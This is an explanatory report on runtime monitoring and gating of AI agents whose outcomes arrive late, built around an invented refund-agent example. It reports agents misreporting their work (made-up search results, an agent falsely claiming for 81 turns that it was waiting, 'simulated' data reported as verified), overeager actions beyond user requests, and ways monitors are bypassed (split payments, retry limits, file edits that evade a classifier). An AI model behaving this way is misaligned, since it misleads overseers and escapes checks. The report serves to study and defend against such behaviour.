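# Checking AI agents' actions at run time when outcomes arrive late

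## What does it mean to verify an action whose outcome is not yet known?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a request, picks a tool such as a database query or a payment function, supplies the inputs, reads the result and picks again. A tool call is one use of a tool. A run is one execution of a task, and its trajectory is the record of everything the agent read, wrote and called during the run. Companies use agents in customer service, healthcare and software engineering. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists actions whose effects may be irreversible, including a misconfigured deployment and an unauthorised payment.

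Runtime verification means checking a program against stated rules while it runs. The name dates from a 2001 workshop, and some early work came from NASA's Ames Research Center, which wanted dependable software for spacecraft and rovers. The alternative is to prove in advance that a program can never break a rule, which requires a model of everything the program might do. Nobody has such a model for an agent whose next step is generated by a language model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore treats runtime monitors as the practical substitute where proof is infeasible.

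A monitor is a program, model or person that reads an agent's events during the run and issues a verdict on each rule: satisfied, violated or still undecided. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives pseudocode for this loop. The monitor appends each new event to the trajectory and evaluates every rule against the trajectory so far. If a rule is violated, it pauses the agent, rolls the step back or calls a person. If the evidence is still inconclusive, it increments a counter and waits for the next event. A gate is a monitor that must approve an action before it goes ahead.

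Evaluating a rule is hard because its conditions may need different kinds of checks. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes how each rule breaks into conditions, and how someone must settle each one with either code, which takes microseconds, or a call to a judge model, which takes seconds and costs money. In the paper's example, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A longer rule gives more chances to choose the wrong kind of check. If each choice is right 95% of the time and the choices are independent, all six choices for a six-condition rule are correct only about 74% of the time.

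Even a perfect check of this kind establishes only that an action fits the rules, given what anyone could find out at the time. Whether the action was right may depend on facts that do not exist yet. An action can also fail the check and still be right. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, describes a flight-booking test in which one of the company's Claude models found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but its solution would have left the customer better off.

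### The refund agent

The rest of this report uses one invented example, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A retailer's agent grants 1,000 refunds a day, each for $200, and pays the customer at once, before the goods are back. One refund in a hundred is wrong, because the parcel holds a cheaper item or never arrives. The retailer confirms whether a refund was wrong 30 days after paying it, when a worker inspects the parcel or it has failed to arrive.

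That makes 10 wrong refunds a day, worth $2,000 in total. By the time the retailer confirms the first day's errors, the agent has granted 30,000 refunds, of which about 300, worth $60,000, are wrong. An action's outcome signal is the late evidence that shows whether the action was right, and its outcome delay is the wait for that evidence. A pending case is a refund still inside the 30 days, and a matured case is one old enough for its signal to have arrived. From the thirtieth day on, the retailer always has about 30,000 pending cases and cannot tell which of them are the about 300 wrong refunds.

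Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* describes a warehouse run by Happy Returns, a company that processes returns. Staff there look for "decoy returns," in which a customer buys one item and sends back a similar, cheaper one. Software flags suspected mismatches and a worker makes the final call. The company's chief operating officer said that one in ten returns is fraudulent. This is the company's own figure for all returns, and we can infer little from it about how often a refund agent would err, so the 1% in the example is only illustrative.

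### Checking before, during and after execution

Dantas and colleagues sort their 38 studies by when the check takes place: before execution in fifteen, at run time in eight, and afterwards in six. The other nine have no defined time for the check.

A check before execution examines the whole plan while every step can still change. It can rule out an irreversible mistake, but only if a whole plan exists. Most of the studies in this group require a finite workflow that someone has laid out beforehand. For instance, the retailer could prove that no path through its refund procedure reaches the payment step without an order lookup, but it could not prove anything like this about an agent that makes up its procedure during the conversation.

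Run-time checking, as the survey defines it, examines each action just before the agent executes it, or at most a few steps ahead. It works even when the agent improvises its plan, and it can stop a $2,000 refund on a $200 order. But it cannot check steps the agent has not yet generated, and blocking a bad step does not produce a good result. The survey cites an experiment with simulated customer-service tasks in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, which the survey recommends replicating.

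After the run, a checker can read the complete trajectory. This is too late to prevent harm during the run, but the operator can learn from the check. It can also lead to a compensating action, which is a later step, such as reclaiming the $200, that offsets an action nobody can undo.

Checks at these moments cannot use evidence that appears only after the run. A check on the complete trajectory covers more than a gate does, but it is still limited to what was recorded during the run. Two trajectories may match word for word even if one customer later sends back the shoes and the other sends back a brick.

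### The timeline of one action

Five points in the life of an action matter here, and for the refund they look like this.

| Point | What happens | What the retailer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model chooses to grant the refund | The request, the order, the policy |
| Execution | The payment function runs | That the call went through |
| Effect | $200 reaches the customer | That the money has gone |
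| First observable evidence | A carrier scans a parcel, or no scan appears | That something is on its way, though not what |
| Confirmed outcome | A worker opens the parcel, or the deadline passes without one | Whether the refund was right |

Delay can occur between any two of these points. Between decision and execution, the grounds for a decision may change. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap, where an approval was valid when issued but no longer holds when the payment goes out. For example, a supervisor approves a refund in the morning, but by the afternoon the customer's bank has already reversed the charge. Their system ties each approval to the facts behind it and rechecks those facts at dispatch. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified 15 approvals invalidated by later changes. It held 14 of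 those actions and compensated for the other, which had already gone through. The comparison system was designed not to recheck anything, so the replay demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often approvals become invalid in a working business.

A command may return long before its work is done. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. The three commands took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average to complete. The agent could see only whether a task was pending or done, and had to work out how long to wait before checking. If an agent checks after five seconds and finds no change, it still can't tell whether its command was right.

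The last stretch, from the effect to a confirmed outcome, is usually the longest, but some evidence may arrive before it ends. For example, a retailer may treat a carrier's scan as a sign of an honest return. The scan is then a proxy, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome signal. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) sets a condition that applies to any such evidence: it must arrive while the decision it concerns is still relevant. A scan on day four comes too late to help decide whether to pay on day zero, but it may help decide whether to pay the same customer again on day five.

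### Why the outcome is late

Four different things can hold up the outcome signal, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the effect itself is slow to appear. Software is the clearest case, since code can pass all its tests and cause trouble only when someone builds on it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) turned 1,377 benchmark tasks into two-step chains. First, they removed working functions and had an agent write them again, keeping only versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. Then they gave an agent a follow-on task, once with the agent's version and once with the human original. The follow-on task failed more often on agent code in 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the other four, agent code did as well or better, though two of those results rest on the same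 16 tasks, which is a small sample.

The two steps in that experiment follow one another directly, so it doesn't measure a delay. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that when the coding agent Copilot changes its own earlier code, it does so a median of 42 days after the team merged that code, compared with 2.8 days for Devin, another coding agent. Such a change doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that later work on agent-written files mostly extends features rather than fixing bugs, so the 42 days are better read as a guide to when somebody comes back to the code.

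In other cases the evidence exists and nobody looks at it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes the usual pattern. The incoming data shift and a model's predictions get worse, but processor and memory readings stay normal, so an operator who watches only those readings thinks the system is healthy. The review also reports that existing tools rarely connect such run-time signals to a person who must act on them. The same could happen at the retailer, where warehouse staff might note every swapped item in a log that the refund team never opens. Reading the log, or carrying out an audit (a deliberate early examination of a sample of actions), takes less work than the other remedies.

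Judging an effect can also take time after someone has noticed it. A cardholder may dispute a payment on the day she sees it, but Prati and de Faria (2026) note in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that fraud is confirmed only once the dispute is resolved, which can take weeks. Faster adjudication might shorten this wait, but more monitoring would not.

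And sometimes no signal ever comes. A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans. It never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have. Prati and de Faria write about classifiers rather than agents, but their notation separates a late signal from a missing one neatly enough to borrow. In simplified form, for an action taken at time k,

observed at time t = [k + Δ ≤ t] × A

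Here Δ is the outcome delay, the bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if anyone ever supplies a signal and 0 otherwise. For a refund granted on day 0, with Δ = 30 and A = 1, the product is 0 on day 12 and 1 from day 30 on. For the rejected applicant, A is 0, so the product stays 0 however long the lender waits.

The difference matters for any statistic based on matured cases. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision and to whether that decision was right, the statistic is only out of date. If the decision determines which cases produce a signal, the statistic is biased, and waiting longer does not correct it. The lender can count the bad borrowers it accepted, but it can't count the good ones it rejected unless it deliberately examines some of the rejected cases. The refund agent has the same problem, because an honest customer whom it wrongly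 refuses may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. The 1% in the example covers only refunds that the agent granted.

In practice, these causes combine. The retailer's 30 days would include time in the post, on a warehouse shelf and on the inspection bench. If a parcel never arrives, there is no event to record, so the retailer has to set a date after which it treats the parcel's absence as the outcome.

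### Delay inside a run and delay after it

The outcome of an action can become known late in a run or after it ends. In the first case, an agent might misread an order number at step 3, build on it for thirty steps, and then fail the final check. In the second, the customer says thank you and the ticket closes, but the harm appears weeks later. To tell the two apart, we can ask, as *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) does for robots, whether the outcome signal reaches the task in time to influence the same episode. If the signal arrives at step 20, the agent can still reread the order number. By day 30 the run is over, and the retailer can only reclaim the money or change how the agent treats the next customer.

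Most experiments on agents study delay inside a run, because a benchmark has to end before someone can score it. Their figures do not apply to delay after a run without further argument. Anthropic defines the outcome of a test as the state of the environment at the end of the trial, such as whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Its sample test for a refund task includes checking for a ticket marked as resolved and a refund marked as processed. This is sensible when developers test without real customers, since there is no parcel to wait for. But all ten of the retailer's wrong refunds on any given day would also be marked as processed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) raises a similar objection to SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, which scores each task on its own and so cannot measure how an agent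 copes with a series of them. The two-step chains of Patel and colleagues continue past the end of the first task, but do not cover the weeks that follow it.

Most deployed agents operate without fast automated signals of correctness, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The paper describes coding agents as a rare exception, because they can compile their work and run tests on it. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, and its builders learn of mistakes from financial losses and from delays in patients' approvals.

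## What can a monitor decide at the moment of action?

When the retailer's agent is about to pay out $200, a monitor can read the trajectory so far, the proposed call and the retailer's databases. With this information it can reach a final verdict on some rules immediately, on others only later, and on some never. Whether and when it can reach a verdict depends on the form of the rule and on what the record contains, so a better model or a faster computer doesn't change it. The theory comes from work on concurrent programs in the 1980s and needs little change for agents.

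### Safety, liveness and the undecided verdict

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, namely those that count as correct. A safety property rules out some bad event: if an execution breaks the property, there is an identifiable point after which nothing can put it right. A liveness property requires some good event, and no finite record can show that the event will never come. Writing P for the property, α for a finite record and β for an infinite continuation of it:

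- Safety: every execution outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- Liveness: for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Many rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a retailer may want a customer to get no second refund until the first parcel is back, and may also want that parcel to come back eventually. The first requirement is a safety property, so a monitor can catch a breach the moment it occurs. If the parcel never comes back, a monitor can never report that breach of the second requirement, a liveness property, because the parcel could still arrive later.

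A monitor works from a finite record of events. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines what it can conclude from that record about rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. A rule is violated if no continuation of the record could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and undecided otherwise. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from making any payment before it has looked up the order. The rule is undecided until the agent does one or the other, and then the verdict is permanent: "violated" if it paid first, "satisfied" if it looked up the order first. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report a pass or a failure while the rule was still undecided. Bauer and colleagues argue that this is misleading because it does not distinguish a rule that has not been broken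 yet from one that can no longer be broken.

One method turns each rule into a state machine that updates with every event and outputs the current verdict. It reports a violation or a success at the first event that makes either one certain. In a test on a published collection of common rule patterns, almost all of the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. Checking a correctly written rule of this kind therefore takes little memory or time.

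For some rules, a monitor can never reach a verdict. Bauer and colleagues adopt a definition by Pnueli and Zaks, under which a rule is monitorable after a given record if the monitor could still report a violation or a success. All safety properties meet this definition, as do all rules that a finite record can confirm and some rules in neither group.

### Five rules for one refund

The retailer might want its monitor to check these five rules.

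| Rule | Can the verdict become "violated"? | Can it become "satisfied"? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $500 without approval | Yes | Yes, for the refund in question | Before payment |
| The goods come back within 30 days | Yes, when day 30 passes | Yes, when they arrive | Any time up to day 30 |
| The goods eventually come back | No | Yes, when they arrive | No fixed limit |
| Every refund is eventually followed by a return | No | No | Never |
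| The customer's claim was true | No | No | Never, from this record |

The approval rule is the easiest to check. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record as if the agent had already made it, then looks for an earlier approval. All the information it needs exists before the money moves. The monitor can never declare the rule "satisfied" for all future refunds, since a later one might break it, but a gate only has to check the proposed refund.

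Even this rule is easy to write badly. An agent could refund a $900 order in two payments of $450, and a gate that checks each call separately would pass both. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that this is the normal case, because a single tool call rarely violates anything and the violation lies in a sequence of calls. In one of their simulated missions, an agent requests protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list to include ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each call is admissible on its own. For the retailer, the remedy is to apply the rule to the total refunded per order.

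The 30-day rule stays undecided until the parcel arrives or the deadline passes, so a monitor can eventually judge it satisfied or violated, but not when the agent pays. If the retailer drops the deadline, the rule becomes "the goods eventually come back", and the monitor can never judge it violated, because a parcel that has been missing for three years might still arrive tomorrow.

If the rule requires every refund to be followed eventually by a return of the goods, the monitor can't report that it is satisfied either. Alpern and Schneider call a rule that any event of one kind is eventually followed by an event of another kind a leads-to property. Even after 10,000 customers in a row send back their goods, the rule isn't satisfied, because the next customer may not. Nor is it violated if 10,000 in a row send back nothing, since all their parcels may still arrive. As long as the agent can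 go on granting refunds, the monitor will report "undecided" every day. A written refund policy might well contain this rule, but a monitor programmed to check it would run without error and could never raise an alarm.

The last rule fails for a different reason. A customer who has posted the shoes and one who has posted a brick can leave identical records, so a monitor must give both the same verdict and be wrong about one. No logic or language model can fix this, because the input doesn't include what is in the parcel. A model could still estimate from the customer's history how likely the claim is to be true, but that is a prediction about customers with similar histories. Someone would have to open the parcel to check this particular claim.

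### What a deadline buys and costs

Without a deadline, the retailer's rule could never raise an alarm. Changing it to "every refund is followed by a return within 30 days" makes it a safety property. The monitor then reports a violation if a parcel has not arrived 30 days after its refund, so it needs a clock as well as a list of events. Bauer and colleagues cover such rules with a timed version of their logic, for which building a monitor is harder but still possible.

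However, the monitor now counts a late parcel as a missing one. Suppose that of each day's ten wrong refunds, five involve a parcel that never arrives and five a parcel containing a cheaper item. Suppose also that every honest parcel arrives by day 30, but 20 of the 990 take more than 14 days. With a 30-day deadline, the monitor reports five violations from each day's refunds, all of them real. With a 14-day deadline it reports 25, of which 20 concern honest customers with slow parcels. But the retailer learns of each missing parcel 16 days sooner, so the number of undetected ones at any time falls from 150 to 70. The right deadline depends on how the retailer responds to an alarm. Emailing a reminder to 20 honest customers does almost no harm, but charging their cards again could drive them away.

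The cheaper items meet both deadlines because their parcels arrive on time. If the rule counts any scanned parcel as a return, the verdict is "satisfied". To catch these items, the retailer would have to base the rule on the inspection instead, and then wait for it.

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict before the deadline if its model of the system rules out some of the ways the record could continue. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes such predictive monitors, which need a shorter record to reach a verdict. For instance, if the customer's return label has expired unused and the warehouse refuses parcels without one, the goods cannot come back, and the monitor can decide before day 30. The early verdict may be wrong if the model is inaccurate, for example because warehouse staff sometimes accept unlabelled parcels.

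### How a gate works

A gate applies such rules before the agent acts. Say the agent proposes to refund $620 for a pair of boots.

1. The software that carries out tool calls intercepts the call before it runs.
2. The gate reads the facts on which the call depends: the order, its price, earlier refunds on it and any approvals.
3. Code evaluates the rules that these facts can settle, such as whether a supervisor has approved a refund above $500.
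4. A model answers the questions that need a reading of the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a refund or for an exchange.
5. The gate allows the call, blocks it, or returns it to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can propose something else.

Kekatos and colleagues intercept events between the agent's planning and its tools, so the record stays accurate even if the planning goes wrong. They first run each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world, then execute it only if the monitor allows it. In their simulations of two military settings and one civil one, this reduced the success rate of attacks to zero with no false alarms. When they left out any of the three kinds of rule (place, timing or the meaning of text), a substantial share of attacks succeeded. They report that the protection fails if the monitor can't observe some of the tools or if someone can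 forge the evidence it reads.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces a gate called JevAct that follows these five steps. It checks a proposal only if it is a write call, which changes something such as a booking, or a hand-off, which ends the agent's attempt by transferring the customer or telling them that nothing more can be done. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into code and yes/no questions. An airline's policy, for example, allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is in business class, or if insurance covers the reason. Code can calculate the hours since booking. The judge, a separate model called Kev, handles questions such as whether the customer saw the details and said yes. It returns a probability for each answer and writes no text.

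The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the judge puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. Otherwise it assumes that the condition holds. This reduces false alarms but lets doubtful calls through. JevAct also returns a write call at most twice, and the harness then carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it, so an agent that repeats a rejected call will have it executed on the third attempt. This limit is meant to keep a mistaken check from blocking the agent forever, but it means that JevAct is not a gate in the strict sense of a monitor whose approval is required.

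AgentSpec, a rule language by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is built around rules instead of such a judge. *Think Before You Act* describes each rule as a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. For the retailer, a rule might run whenever the agent calls the payment function, and block the call if the amount is above $500 and no approval is on file. Kekatos and colleagues class AgentSpec among the tools that check one call at a time and so miss violations spread over several calls. Dantas and colleagues group the AgentSpec study with others that have clear methods but use curated tests and have not been independently replicated.

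Microsoft Research's *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues) also compiles policy into code. It starts from a retail policy in ordinary English and has a language model extract conditions that anyone could check, such as "a refund must go to the original payment method". The system then generates a verifier for each condition, in Python or in the proof language Lean, which people can review once. At run time, the system fills in the variables from the conversation. If the agent tries to send the money to the wrong card, the verifier reports the error and the agent can correct itself. For reversible calls, the checks run alongside the agent and interrupt it only when they find an error. Holding back irreversible calls until more is known is a separate technique, covered in a later section. If verification fails, the agent provides no answer, whereas JevAct eventually lets the agent proceed.

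Bhat and colleagues report accuracy 10 percentage points above methods that simply use more computation on each answer, and 100% soundness, meaning that every output passed the verifiers. The verifiers themselves could still be wrong or miss part of the policy, and such systems often fail when translating ordinary language into formal rules. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Short Python checks are probably easier to get right than planning problems, but JevAct's checks also needed repair. The first version of its airline code raised a false alarm on 11.3% of correct write calls. After the compiling model was shown some of the flagged calls and asked to fix any bugs, the rate on held-out tasks fell to 1.4%.

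### A learned model in place of written rules

Someone has to write every rule that these gates enforce. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes instead to learn a model of the agent's behaviour and use it to compute how likely the agent is to succeed. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. AgentGuard monitors the agent's tool calls, counts how often each action leads to each state, and updates the probabilities after every step. Koohestani gives the example of an agent that repairs software bugs. In the learned model, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%.

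A program called a model checker then computes quantities such as the maximum probability of reaching the state "fixed". To see what this involves, suppose the refund agent cannot find an order. Asking the customer for the number leads to the order 80% of the time, and searching by name leads to it 50% of the time. Once the agent has the order, it completes the task 90% of the time. The maximum probability of success is then

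max(0.8 × 0.9, 0.5 × 0.9) = max(0.72, 0.45) = 0.72

The operator can step in if the maximum chance of success falls below a threshold. But the 72% maximum assumes that the agent picks the better action, and an agent that always searches by name will succeed only 45% of the time. A low maximum is therefore stronger evidence that the agent will fail than a high maximum is that it will succeed.

The method also depends on which states a developer has defined, since AgentGuard does not discover them. The monitor can detect "refund processed" within seconds but "refund right" only after 30 days, so any probability the model learns for the second state describes the agent and customers of a month ago. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no detection rates. The next section covers whether such forecasts can identify failing runs in practice.

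### What JevAct achieved in tests

*Think Before You Act* compares each of eleven language models with and without the gate. It uses two sets of simulated customer-service tasks, one for an airline and one for a telecoms company, and BFCL, a set of tasks that require a series of function calls. Each agent attempted each task three times. The table shows how the gate changed the share of tasks an agent solved in all three attempts, which measures reliability as well as skill.

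| Task set | Tasks | Agents that improved | Mean change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 114 | 8 of 8 | +16.9 points | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| Airline | 50 | 4 of 6 | +3.0 points | −4.0 to +10.0 |
| BFCL | 800 | 9 of 9 | +3.2 points | +0.1 to +9.6 |

The large telecoms gains fit the mistake agents tend to make there, which is giving up too early. The policy lists the troubleshooting steps and the conversation shows which ones the agent has skipped, so the record already contains the evidence that a hand-off is premature. On the airline tasks, the hand-off check was switched off because in offline tests it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in otherwise successful runs. That left the check on write calls, which seldom intervened. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, it returned 0.08 proposals per run. With 50 tasks, each task accounts for two percentage points, so the two declines amount to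 one task and two tasks.

The telecoms gains may not be robust. A language model plays the customer in these tests, and the main results used GPT-4.1. With gpt-oss-120b as the customer, the gain disappeared. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts changed by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). Whether a gate helps with real customers may therefore depend on whether they behave more like GPT-4.1 or gpt-oss-120b.

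An agent might also do better because it gets to try again. A placebo gate tested this by returning every write call once, whether it was right or wrong. With one attempt per airline task, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time both without a gate and with the placebo, 57.1% with the judge's questions alone, 68% with the code checks alone and 72% with both. For this agent the content of the verdicts mattered, and the code checks provided most of the benefit. For gpt-oss-120b the content did not seem to matter. Returning its calls at random raised its three-attempt success from 32% to 42%, and the full gate did no better.

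### The false acceptance rate

Task success shows whether a gate helps an agent finish its work. A retailer that pays out money also needs to know the gate's false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong actions it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of right actions that the gate stops.

JevAct reports false acceptance and false alarm rates for the judge without the code checks, measured on 260 write calls from the airline tasks. The judge accepted 69 of the 101 wrong calls (a false acceptance rate of 68%) and stopped two of the 159 right ones (a false alarm rate of 1.3%). Even if it had answered every compiled question correctly, it would have accepted 42 of the wrong calls, or about 42%, because the questions encode the airline's policy, and a call can comply with the policy and still not be what the customer asked for.

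Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides such a weakness when wrong actions are rare. For example, the retailer could use one of three gates to check its 1,000 daily refunds, of which ten are wrong. The first gate approves everything, the second has roughly the error rates of JevAct's judge, and the third is stricter. The wrong refunds break no written rule, so we assume that the second and third gates use signs such as the customer's past returns.

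| Gate | Wrong refunds stopped (of 10) | Right refunds stopped (of 990) | Accuracy | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Like JevAct's judge | 3 | 12 | 98.1% | 70% |
| Stricter | 8 | 20 | 97.8% | 20% |

Ranking the three gates by accuracy reverses the order that someone trying to stop bad refunds would want. The gate that checks nothing ranks first, and the one that saves $1,600 of the daily $2,000 ranks last. Whether the stricter gate is worth having depends on how much it costs to make 20 honest customers wait.

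Anthropic has measured the false alarm and false acceptance rates of a widely used gate. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people tire of this and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier handles much of the approval. Its first stage is a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and its second is a slower model that reasons about whatever the filter flags. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real requests from inside Anthropic. The false acceptance rate was 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% on 52 overeager actions, in which the agent did more than the user had asked for.

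The 17% miss rate matters most for ordinary work, but it comes from a small sample with about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The measured rate also depends heavily on which cases the testers choose. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with a false acceptance rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The agent made many of the risky changes in that test through file edits that bypass the classifier.

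In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, replacing human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 3% figure doesn't show how often users make mistakes, because nobody knows how many of the requests deserved rejection. If 3% did, users may be catching every one. The higher rate for plans, though, suggests that people look harder at one consequential question than at a long series of small ones.

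The retailer cannot calculate its gate's false acceptance rate from ordinary operations, even after 30 days. The rate is the number of wrong refunds that the gate accepted, divided by all the wrong refunds that the agent proposed. Inspections supply the first number, but the second includes wrong refunds that the gate stopped. Like the lender's rejected applicants, these leave no outcome signal. To estimate the rate, the retailer could let a small random share of the refunds it would have stopped go ahead and see what comes back, or it could test the gate on past cases whose outcomes it already knows.

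### When the judge repeats the worker's errors

A retailer whose gate lets through too many wrong refunds might add a second gate. How much this helps depends on whether the two gates miss the same ones. If each gate has a false acceptance rate of 20% and their errors are independent, both miss a wrong refund with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so an average of 4 in every 100 wrong refunds get past both.

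Suppose that 15 of every 100 wrong refunds look flawless in the record, and that both gates read the same record. Each gate passes all 15 and also misses 5 of the remaining 85, which makes 20 in total, as before. If the gates' errors on those 85 are independent, both gates miss about 0.3 of them (85 × 5/85 × 5/85), so about 15.3 of every 100 wrong refunds get through. The second gate therefore cuts the misses from 20 to 15.3, whereas it would cut them to 4 if all the gates' errors were independent. A third gate that reads the same record would still pass the 15 that look flawless.

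In general, if each of two checks misses a share p of the wrong actions and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this gives 4% for ρ = 0 and 20% for ρ = 1, where the second check adds nothing. The 15.3% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. A retailer can estimate its own figure by running both checks on refunds it knows to be wrong and counting how many both miss.

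The same arithmetic applies to an agent and the judge that reviews it. An agent may grant a refund because the customer's message is convincing. If the judge has only that message and the agent's account of it, it has the same reasons to approve. Using a different model as the judge removes reasoning mistakes that only one of the two makes, but adds no evidence about what is in the parcel. Different models may also reason similarly. *Think Before You Act* cites a preprint by Rao and Callison-Burch in which a decision model of the type used in JevAct made errors that overlapped with those of ordinary language-model judges.

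One partial remedy is to withhold the agent's explanations from the judge. According to samsen-knowledge's *claude code auto mode sonnet classifier*, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. For a refund, the judge would read the customer's messages and the proposed payment, and would have to decide whether the payment is justified without the agent's explanation.

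How much a second reader can achieve with the same record depends on how often that record contains evidence the agent overlooked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study concludes that independent judges reading this unused evidence would catch most of the errors. This is an estimate, because the study ran no such judges, and a language model did the annotation. Still, the results suggest that many agents fail even though the record contains the facts they need, in which case a second reader of the same record is worth adding.

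In the other 28% of the runs, nothing in the trajectory contradicted the error, so a judge that saw only the trajectory could not have detected it. Most of the retailer's wrong refunds are of this kind. Another check would help with these only if it used a source that the agent did not, such as the payment processor's list of past disputes. It could then stop a customer who has sent back a brick before, but someone doing so for the first time would still get the $200.

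## Can a failing run be recognised before it ends?

A gate checks one proposed action, but an operator can also use a monitor to estimate from the steps so far whether the whole run will fail. A good early estimate would leave time to stop the agent, correct it or pass the customer to a person. How early the monitor can produce one depends on when errors occur and whether failing runs look different from successful ones before the end.

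### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs for which they report where that error occurred, the median position was 18% of the way through, or about step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between that error and the wrong output was 67% of the run. They cite *Failure as a Process*, which analysed 1,794 coding-agent trajectories and found that the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

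In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. In 11%, it misread or dropped something in its input.

Such errors can persist even when they are easy to see. One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Even a crude rule that raises an alarm after ten turns without progress would have caught this run early.

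In most of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence of the error, but no agent acted on it. The agents usually didn't mention this evidence, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs. Agents often responded by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief. For example, a refund agent with the wrong order number might respond to an alarm by searching for the same number again.

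These figures have several weaknesses. A language model did the annotation, and nobody has yet measured how closely human annotators would agree with it. In 59% of the 88 runs where a human had also labelled the decisive mistake, the model's choice was within one step of the human's. The study covers only failed runs, so we don't know how often successful runs contain contradicting evidence. If most do, a monitor that raises an alarm at every contradiction would interrupt many successful runs.

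Some failures have little to do with what the agents did. The model provider's content filter crashed 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### How to score a prediction

A failure predictor reads the trajectory up to the current step and scores how likely the run is to fail. It can't use later steps, the run's final length or the outcome. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it.

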